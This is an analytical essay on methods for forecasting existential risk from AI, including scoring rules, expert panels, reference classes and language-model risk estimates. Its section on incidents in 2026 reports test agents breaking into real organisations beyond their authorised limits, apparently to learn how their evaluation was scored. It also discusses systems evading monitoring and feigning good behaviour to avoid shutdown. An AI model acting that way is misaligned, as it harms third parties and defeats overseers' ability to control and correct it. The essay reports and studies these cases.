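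Karger and colleagues discuss this problem and three others. They answer that nobody should expect bias from teams with strong records, but those records come from short-range questions. A forecaster may also ignore something she knows if she thinks the other team doesn't know it. Large teams help, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This doesn't help when the information is what an AI company's employee knows about an unreleased model. Organisers can discourage laziness by asking outside judges to grade forecasters' written reasons. They can also keep team membership secret and use more than two teams, which makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to agree on a number.

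In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on ten questions about subjects such as Covid-19, the weather and oil prices, all due to resolve by the end of that month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One competed for $100 prizes based on accuracy. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters. The third, a control group, knew that its prizes would be awarded at random. The table gives the groups' median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

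| What the prize depended on | People | Error of central estimates | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the main measure as people who tried to be right, but slightly worse when the researchers scored the whole range of values each person considered possible. Both groups had a reason to be accurate, and both clearly beat the control group.

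This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put effort into a question, at least when they have to match an accurate panel. The 17 superforecasters who took part had a median error of −0.87 on the main measure, so they were a good target. Nobody knows which group's forecasts of extinction would be a good target. If both teams share a mistake, the method will reward them for repeating it.

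*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends the method for existential risk, and suggests that forecasters could also predict which explanations their peers will find insightful or which policies they will think most effective. To preserve minority views, organisers can separately ask each person for her own probability, even though they can't reward it.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

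Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is meant to reward honest opinions even when they are unpopular. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The organiser scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares, so an answer earns a positive score if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

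The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks whether extinction is more than 10% likely after a misaligned superhuman AI is deployed. Those who believe "yes" expect 35% of respondents to say yes, those who believe "no" expect 15%, and everyone knows both groups' predictions. Each person can then work out which answer should score better.

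| Respondent's real opinion | Share of "yes" she expects | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 0.55 | −0.17 |
| No | 15% | −0.13 | 0.04 |

Respondents who believe "yes" and those who believe "no" both expect to score better by answering honestly. A respondent who believes "yes" thinks those who believe "no" underestimate how many people agree with her, so she expects "yes" to be more common than the average prediction. If 30% say yes, the average prediction for "yes" is about 19%, and everyone who answered "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.19), or about 0.44.

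In a 2017 experiment cited by Karger and colleagues, Frank and colleagues found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. Karger and colleagues also mention a variant called choice-matching, which scores each person partly on the predictions of others who gave the same answer. The proof for choice-matching assumes, among other things, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common each type of respondent is.

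Published surveys weaken the incentive to answer honestly. If 30% of researchers say yes and everyone, having read this, predicts 30%, both answers score ln 1 = 0, so honesty adds nothing to a respondent's score. AI researchers see their field's survey results in the news, so their predictions may depend more on the latest coverage than on their own opinions. Few respondents could check the mathematics, so most would have to trust the organiser's claim that honest answers score better, and even honest answers could be wrong.

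### Markets that settle on an opinion

A contract about extinction can have value if its payout depends on what people think before the outcome is known. Suppose that in 2031 a panel will estimate the chance of extinction by 2100, and a contract will pay one cent for each percentage point. If the panel says 8%, the holder gets 8 cents. A trader who expects the panel to be well informed then has a reason to work out today what the evidence will look like in 2031.

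The price would still leave out the risk of extinction before the contract settles. Suppose a trader sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, including a 2% chance that it happens before the contract settles in 2031. She collects only if humanity survives until then, and the remaining risk would then be 8/98, or about 8.2%. If she expects the panel to agree with her, she should value the contract at about 8.2 cents, not 10. The price omits little of the risk if the panel reports soon, but it could omit most of it for someone who expects superhuman AI within five years.

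In 2023 Siddarth Srinivasan and colleagues proposed a "self-resolving" market, which needs no outside panel. Traders state probabilities one after another, and the market may close at random after each statement. Everyone except the last few traders then gets a score based on the final forecast. If that forecast is r, a trader who stated q scores r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q), which is highest when q = r. With a final forecast of 5%, stating 5% scores −0.20, stating 20% scores −0.29, and stating 0% scores −∞, so 0% is no longer a safe answer.

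Traders are scored against the final forecast instead of the true outcome because the last trader has seen everyone else's forecasts and so knows the most. This makes sense if each trader adds new information. But if early traders name a familiar number such as 10% and later ones repeat it, they will all score well without having learned anything about AI.

Traders can also bet on a survey's result. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) is a play-money market on the median answer to the five-way question in AI Impacts' next survey. It resolves "yes" if the median researcher gives more than 5% to an extremely bad long-run effect. In May 2026 the price was 69%, which was the probability that the median would exceed 5%, not the probability of extinction. A trader who thought AI was harmless could reasonably have paid that price, because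 the bet was on the researchers' answers.

The market also shows how hard it is to write such a contract. AI Impacts had run surveys in both 2023 and 2024, and traders argued over which was the "next" one until the market's creator chose the 2024 round. One trader asked for confirmation that the median for a different question, about losing control of AI, would not count. The threshold is also a problem, because so many researchers answer exactly 5% that a few switching to 6% could decide the market.

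### A predicted vote reported as a probability

FRI itself once confused a forecast of opinions with a forecast of events. In November 2025 it published the first results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can write Pulitzer-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks.

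FRI asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened, not how probable each scenario was. It chose this wording because no objective test can settle which scenario came closest, but FRI can count the panel's votes and score the predictions against them.

Two readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and someone who is 99% sure of it will both answer 30%. The predicted share also depends on how reliable the forecaster thinks the panel is. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. FRI scored squared errors, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If FRI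 had scored absolute errors, her best answer would have been 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Inferring an expert's own probability from her answer is just as uncertain. If an expert with the same view of the panel answered 23%, her own probability of rapid progress would be below 5%. An answer is sure to equal the expert's own probability only if she expects every panellist to choose correctly. Some of the panel may also have misread the question. One respondent, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had given his own probability.

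FRI corrected the report within about three weeks. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. FRI's researchers defended the question, saying that they wanted forecasts they could score and that the panel's collective judgement may be more reliable than any one member's. They also pointed out that it was one of 18 questions and that the report's main findings had other support. These points are fair, but many readers wanted to know how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, and they can't learn that from the corrected report.

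One critic suggested asking each expert for her own probability, then for the chance that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it did happen. FRI could score at least some of the predictions about the panel, and readers would also have each expert's own view.

### Looking for questions that resolve sooner

Researchers can also ask about nearer events that would change people's estimates of extinction, and score those forecasts. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues developed a method called conditional trees for finding such events. Each tree is a diagram that starts with a person's current estimate and branches according to whether certain events happen, with a new estimate at the end of each branch.

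The researchers interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. They then named events that would greatly raise their estimates and that they considered at least 10% likely by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. A separate team turned their ideas into questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. The interviews produced 75 questions, and the researchers offered interviewees $1,000 if their ideas led to one of the best.

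To rank the questions, the researchers measured each one's value of information, the amount by which learning the answer should reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction. It takes account of both how far the answer would move her and how likely she thinks each answer is. For an extinction probability P, uncertainty is H(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P). If a forecaster gives the event a probability c, and her estimate P would become P₁ if it happened and P₀ if it didn't, the value of information is

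H(P) − [c × H(P₁) + (1 − c) × H(P₀)].

Dividing this by H(P) gives the share of her uncertainty that she expects the answer to remove. Suppose she puts extinction at 1%. Learning whether an event happens would remove about 7% of her uncertainty on average if the event has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 3%. If the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 50%, the average is only about 3%, because the event is so unlikely.

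Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. The most informative, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and an ineffective response to them, removed 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average. A popular question about language models playing chess removed almost none.

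Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among those that resolve later, the interview questions were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

The ninefold figure exaggerates the advantage of the interviews themselves. Most of the 13 questions had been selected using quick ratings from the same eight superforecasters, while the researchers chose the ten others mainly for their popularity. A fairer test would compare questions selected in the same way from both sources. Because there were so few forecasters, a single strong opinion also accounted for much of the top-ranked 2030 question's score. Learning the answer to even one of the better 2030 questions would remove only about 1.2% of uncertainty on average, so most forecasters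 would barely change their estimates.

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they expected questions for 2050 to 2070 to remove 5.9% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.63% for questions that resolve by 2030. They rated one question as the most informative: whether an aligned AI system with broadly human-level abilities would still not exist by 2070. They expected the answer to remove nearly 15% of their uncertainty, while the sceptical superforecasters expected it to remove 0.37% of theirs. Conditional trees are therefore a limited replacement for a direct score, because the answers that would most change the worried experts' minds may come too late to be useful.

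A large conditional estimate also doesn't mean that the event causes extinction. Karger and colleagues give the example of face masks. A forecaster may predict more Covid-19 deaths if a government mandates masks, even if she thinks masks save lives, because governments are likelier to mandate them in a bad outbreak. Similarly, someone might raise her estimate of AI extinction after a government shut down a system, because the shutdown was evidence of how dangerous such systems had become, but this wouldn't imply that governments should avoid shutdowns.

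Forecasters found the conditional questions hard. Several first gave answers that broke the rules of probability, such as rating extinction together with a warning event as more likely than extinction overall. The survey software flagged these answers and prompted them to revise. Coherent answers may still be poor predictions of how forecasters will react to the events, and nobody can check them until the outcomes are known. The researchers suggest questioning the same people again in the 2030s. If a sceptic had said that an event would raise her estimate from 0.2% to 3%, but she stayed at 0.2% after it happened, her original answer would have been a poor guide to what could change her mind.

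## Track records, incidents and historical comparisons

FRI's 2022 tournament also asked about nearer-term events, and 38 of its 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. FRI published the scores in September 2025.

### How the tournament's forecasters did

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate in a forecasting tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Both superforecasters and experts easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules,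 one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what in fact happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
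| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because faster general progress in AI would raise all four scores together. Multiplying the probabilities in each column treats the results as independent and gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. The true ratio is much smaller, though it still favours the experts.

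The experts did not have this advantage on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, but they were right to do so only in AI. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot from it.

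Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the risks by 2100. Few questions have resolved, so luck affects a person's score a good deal, which would hide a weak relationship. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the scores so far are little help in deciding whose estimates of long-term risk to believe.

The superforecasters were too slow to expect capable AI, which is a reason to raise their extinction estimates where those depend on when such AI arrives. It matters less for estimates of what happens after deployment. When FRI told superforecasters and experts to assume artificial general intelligence by 2070, the superforecasters' median for extinction was still only a sixth of the experts'.

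Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat assuming nothing would change, and no evidence that it beat assuming trends would continue. But pooling could not correct the participants' shared underestimate of AI progress.

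### Forecasts from the newer panel

Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) Longitudinal Expert AI Panel have had less time to resolve, but AI progress overtook one of them within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, FRI asked what the best AI system would score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or more, and the median forecast for 2030 was reached about five years early.

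One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The miss is smaller than it sounds, but it is an underestimate, like the misses from 2022. The top quarter of superforecasters avoided it, expecting at least 60% by 2030.

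Another question was when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of human and AI forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the answers in February 2026. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complained that FRI's blog post left out the nuance in the full report. Later results suggest that AI has caught up with superforecasters, but not that it has overtaken them. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, FRI tested whether one leading system, from Cassi AI, was more accurate than superforecasters. The result was p = 0.41, so the difference could easily be chance.

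The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a round that will allow further checks, in which panellists forecast METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Like the questions above, this one is about what AI can do, so a forecaster could get all of them right and still be badly wrong about what a misaligned system would do with its abilities.

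### What it would take to test a 1% forecast

Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 1% chance and another gives each of them 5%. Each event that doesn't happen favours the first forecaster by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042 to 1. After *n* questions without an event, the ratio is (0.99/0.95)ⁿ, which reaches 20 to 1 when *n* is 73. A single event favours the second forecaster by 5 to 1, which cancels out 39 questions without an event.

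The tournament's 38 resolved questions are therefore too few. Even if all of them had been of this kind and none of the events had happened, the ratio would be slightly below 5 to 1.

Extinction forecasts are harder to test because there is only one world to observe. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, and the AI experts gave it 3%. Evidence favouring the superforecasters by 20 to 1 would require about 113 independent worlds that all reached 2100 without AI extinction. The forecasts for 2030 will resolve sooner, but they were 0.0001% and 0.02%, so equally strong evidence would require about 15,000 worlds.

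Organisers could instead test people on many 1% forecasts about ordinary events, and collect 73 answers within a year. This would show whether people can tell 1% from 5% on subjects where they have relevant experience. But someone who is well calibrated about elections and earthquakes might still have no idea how a superhuman AI would behave.

Forecasters may even score well on the short-range questions by always predicting no change. Many of the resolved questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is partly why the two simple rules did so well. The same habit would be disastrous on the long-range questions, because a forecaster could be right about extinction every year until it happened and still fail to predict it.

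Some questions that resolve in 2030 can at least help show which group forecasts AI progress better. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but otherwise it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

### The incidents of 2026

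The milder outcomes are easier to study, because AI systems have begun to act outside their authorised limits and people have had to stop them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored.

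The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered that its agents were probably responsible on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and moved to contain them that day. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

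These cases show that shutdown can succeed after containment fails. Each time, the systems reached computers they were not supposed to touch, and people then regained control. Break-ins on this scale would probably cause less harm than a billion-dollar threshold for serious harm, in which case each incident would count as a successful shutdown.

The pauses also give some support to the Carlsmith reviewers who expected early failures to prompt corrections. They are little evidence against Nate Soares's more pessimistic view, which is about systems strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage.

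A success rate calculated from these incidents would be a poor guide to superhuman AI. The list includes only incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it leaves out any system that escaped attention. Success also depended on the systems being able to do little before people intervened. A nine-day delay is tolerable when the agents are breaking into a website to study a scoring system, but it might be fatal if a system could use that time to copy itself widely. A superhuman system that expected people to switch it off might also behave well until they no longer could.

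If the next six incidents all end in a successful shutdown, the result would favour a forecaster who gives each shutdown a 10% chance of failing over one who gives it 50%, by about 34 to 1. This would be good evidence about systems like today's. It would not help us choose between two forecasters who both expect present systems to be easy to stop but disagree about whether superhuman ones will be.

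Developers can also improve their monitoring after each incident, so they could catch misbehaving systems at a higher rate even as the systems become more capable. A forecaster needs to know whether monitoring improves faster than the systems' ability to evade it, and a handful of incidents from one summer can't show that.

### Few questions about shutdown

None of the tournaments, surveys and panels described so far asked how likely an attempted shutdown is to succeed. The closest question, from McCaslin and colleagues, covers attempts to disable or destroy a power-seeking AI, including failed ones. The July incident resembles such an attempt, but counting it would require judging whether the agents were seeking power and whether containing them cost at least $5 million.

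FRI's panel question about government restrictions leaves out systems already released. Its 2023 question covers only whether AI could avoid being shut down, but the success of a shutdown also depends on how quickly people notice the problem and whether they agree to act.

A more direct question would be whether every copy of a system stops running within, say, 30 days of a developer or government ordering it off. Forecasters could give separate answers for systems that can copy themselves to outside computers and systems that cannot. If incidents continue, some of these forecasts will resolve within a year or two, which cannot happen with forecasts of extinction.

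### Forecasting from past cases

When an event has no track record, a forecaster can start from a *reference class*, a set of past cases that seem similar. She finds how often the outcome occurred in those cases, then adjusts for what is different this time. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" usually produces more realistic estimates than reasoning from the details of the case.

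Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied the method to superhuman AI. He collected dozens of frequencies from several reference classes and derived priors from them, meaning probabilities before any adjustment. The prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The table gives his figures for extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI.

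| Past cases | What he counted | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions (none) | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Estimated chance of extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

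The average in the top row is more than 1,200 times the one in the bottom row. There are reasons to use both classes. Many people fear superhuman AI because of what humans did to less intelligent animals, but it is also one of many things that people have claimed could end humanity, and most of those turn out to be very unlikely to do so. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species cases and the next most to the other threats. He thinks the estimate from the other threats is probably too low, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and a system that pursues goals might do it on purpose.

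### Which species count

The choice of class matters just as much within a single row. About half of megafauna species, the largest animals, died out between roughly 38,000 and 2,000 BCE, after humans reached their habitats. If the arrival of superhuman AI is like the arrival of humans, the starting figure is 50%. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The figure falls to 6.25% when averaged over all eight species, and to 0.11% when averaged over 450 species of primate.

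The same extinctions can therefore support a high probability or a very low one. A worried forecaster can argue that only humans have the kind of general intelligence that matters. A sceptic can reply that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but, as Carlsmith has observed, have never controlled what happens to them.

Forecasters also have to choose which victims to compare humans to. The 50% is for megafauna, but extinction rates look different for mammals in general. Freitas-Groff projects from current threats that 15.9% of mammal species will die out within a century. Each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised a native bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters had no such effect. Humans are large and slow to reproduce, like many megafauna, but are also numerous and live almost everywhere, like rats.

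Humans took tens of thousands of years to cause the megafauna extinctions, and forecasters must decide how fast an AI would cause similar losses. If it worked at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in its first ten years. If the effect depends on the amount of computation done, Freitas-Groff estimates that about a quarter of the losses would occur in the first ten years and all of them within fifty.

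### What past inventions can show

No invention has caused human extinction, but this doesn't show that the risk is zero. One standard approach, the Jeffreys prior, starts as if we had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance that the next such invention causes extinction is 0.5/(*n* + 1).

The answer then depends on how someone counts the inventions. From a list of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked those for which he could imagine a story that ended in something like extinction. For the first ten years after an invention, he got 4.5% when he grouped similar inventions into categories, which corresponds to ten categories, and 0.5% when he counted them individually, which corresponds to about ninety inventions. Grouping the same inventions into three categories would have given 12.5%.

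He suggests treating these figures as upper limits because they are based only on the list of inventions and ignore other evidence, such as humans having survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The figures come mostly from the half an extinction assumed at the start, which nobody observed.

Extrapolating from the damage done by existing AI systems is even less reliable. Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen deadly incidents in a public database of AI incidents, and used several statistical curves to estimate the yearly chance of one that killed 8 billion people. The normal curve, which makes extreme events extremely rare, gave zero. A Pareto curve, which allows for a few enormous events, gave about 1 in 43,000 when he counted only people killed directly, and 1 in 9,600 when he also counted indirect deaths and people repressed. None of the curves passed a statistical test of how well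 they fitted the data.

The same difficulty arises with recoverable catastrophe, although history has many more examples of it. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 51 catastrophes since 1500 and estimates that events killing 10% of people occur about once in five centuries. At that rate, the chance of one between now and 2100 is about 14%, before adding any risk from superhuman AI. In FRI's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe this size from any cause if AI progress is rapid, and typically attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI. Taken at face value, this leaves about 5% for all other causes, so the experts seem to consider those causes much less dangerous than the historical rate suggests. Better medicine and greater wealth might justify the lower figure, or the experts may not have started from a historical rate.

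The same source found that the frequency of catastrophes is roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed. If that held up to 100%, we would expect human extinction about once every 5,000 years, or about 40 times in the past 200,000 years. The pattern must therefore break down somewhere between a large disaster and extinction, but the record of past disasters doesn't show where.

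### Conquests and the share that AI might control

Historical conquests suggest that an AI takeover would lead to disempowerment rather than extinction. In the early sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with small forces, and Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. People who treat these conquests as precedents for AI takeover argue that a limited advantage in technology and strategy can be enough to defeat a much larger society. Critics reply that disease contributed heavily to the Spanish victories in the Americas, though it does not explain Albuquerque's.

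These three cases can show that such a takeover is possible, but not how often one succeeds, because they are famous for having succeeded. A fair count would include failures, such as Albuquerque's own attack on Aden in 1513. Even a complete list would not settle whether a takeover would be permanent. Most of the conquered territories regained independence as the empires that held them weakened, in some cases after three centuries. A forecaster would have to decide whether a superhuman AI would ever weaken in that way.

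For takeover, Freitas-Groff used different reference classes, including how much land humans have taken from other animals and how much of the economy governments and companies control. His priors for the share of humanity's current resources that superhuman AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16–26%. An average share of 20% could mean that AI systems are certain to control a fifth of everything, which would leave humans in charge, or that they have a one-in-five chance of controlling everything, so it can't be read as a 20% chance of takeover. The summary also contains at least one error, because the average it gives for the AI share of the economy (30.5%) is lower than the minimum (34.3%).

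The classes also differ in how well they match the condition that the AI is misaligned. Early humans did not share the aims of the mammoths they hunted, and the mammoths had no chance to choose human aims, so the species cases resemble an AI that its developers have failed to align. Freitas-Groff notes that the species figure is too high as an overall estimate if developers might succeed. But that possibility is no reason to lower the figure for the period after a misaligned system is deployed. Most inventions have no aims, so a class of inventions provides little evidence about a system that pursues its own.

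Critics call arguments over reference classes "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep citing cases that favour its view. Freitas-Groff agrees that this happens but still finds the exercise useful, because it shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, he wrote that his own final probabilities were all higher than the priors he had derived from his reference classes.

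## Estimates given by language models

Asking language models the same questions costs a tiny fraction of what a tournament does. On 6 November 2026, Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena put AI Impacts' general question about human extinction or severe disempowerment to about 250 models, at a total cost of about $35. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the results for 241 models from 33 developers.

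Kauk asked each model for a probability, a 90% confidence range for it, the most likely cause, and a short justification. Many models have a setting for how long they reason before answering, so Kauk asked five times at every setting and averaged the five answers. The models could not search the web.

### Close agreement on 10%

The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. Averaging each model's answers across runs slightly understates the spread because random differences cancel out. Based on how much each model's answers varied, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of the reported 4.6, compared with 23 for the researchers.

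Like the researchers' answers, the 10% covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and does not assume that anyone deploys a misaligned superhuman AI.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Newer models' estimates were not clearly higher or lower than those of older models, but they varied less. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the stated range, mostly by raising the top. The top of the range was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at the medium one.

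At the default settings, 88% of answers named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, 10% named competitive pressure, and almost none named malicious use. These percentages measure only how often the models named each cause as the most likely. A model that attributed 40% of the danger to loss of control and 20% to each of the other three causes would name loss of control every time. An overall 10% probability of catastrophe therefore doesn't imply an 8.8% probability of catastrophe through loss of control. The options also overlap, because a race between companies is one reason someone might deploy a system that nobody can control.

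### Why 241 answers are not 241 judgments

Averaging helps less when respondents make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* respondents reduces error only as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging 241 models reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones.

Different language models may make the same mistakes because developers train them on much of the same text, including published surveys and statements by well-known researchers. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources are mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and may have influenced others that don't mention them. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and warns that they may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

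Language models also share errors on questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models from different companies on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always answered about 50%, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors.

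*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the wrong answers that models choose. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions and 42% on another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, so the close agreement among newer models in Kauk's study is not a sign that they are right.

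How developers align a model can also shift its estimates. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. They compared raw models with the chat versions that developers had produced by further training. This training raised the sum of the two probabilities by 15 to 41 percentage points in all four pairs from Meta's Llama family and lowered it by 6 to 16 points in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family.

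Cho and Koshiyama call a sum above 100% optimism. But success and failure are interchangeable in their formula, so such a sum could also mean that the models overestimate the probability of whatever event they are asked about. Kauk asked only about the catastrophe. If he had also asked how likely humanity was to avoid it, the models might not have answered 90%.

### Possible signs of more than an echo

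Kauk points out that more expensive models gave higher estimates and that models gave wider ranges after longer reasoning, two patterns that go beyond repeating an average of human opinion. In other experiments, models could to some degree predict which questions they would answer correctly and describe tendencies they had acquired in training, which suggests they have some self-knowledge. If this self-knowledge grows with ability, recent models' estimates might be based partly on what such systems can do. Kauk says his results would fit this explanation but do not establish it.

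The lack of a trend over time counts against the idea that greater ability raises the estimates. If it did, newer models would give higher estimates at any given price, because a model released in 2026 is generally much more capable than one sold at the same price in 2024. Expensive models may give higher estimates because they retain more of what worried experts have written. Even if a model knew itself accurately, that knowledge would be about present systems, while most of the danger comes from later ones.

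Kauk proposes testing whether stated risks follow measured abilities, and whether they persist in models trained without the published estimates. The second test would be more revealing, but it would require training a capable model on filtered text and deciding how much to remove. A model that had seen every argument for AI risk but no percentages would still draw on human opinion.

### Checking coherence without waiting for outcomes

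Nobody can yet score these estimates, but researchers can check whether a model's answers are consistent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) describes a system that turns forecasting questions into sets of related ones, asks a model each question separately, and checks the answers against ten rules of probability. The rules cover an event's negation, its combinations with other events and its conditional probabilities.

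To measure violations of different rules on one scale, they treat the model's probabilities as prices and calculate the profit a trader could make whatever happened. If the model gives an event probability *a* and its negation probability *b*, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The score is zero when *a* and *b* sum to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues set for failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check more than half the time. The threshold is lenient for very small probabilities. A model that put extinction at 0.1% and its avoidance at 99% would score 0.005 and pass, even though its second answer implies a 1% risk of extinction, ten times its first answer.

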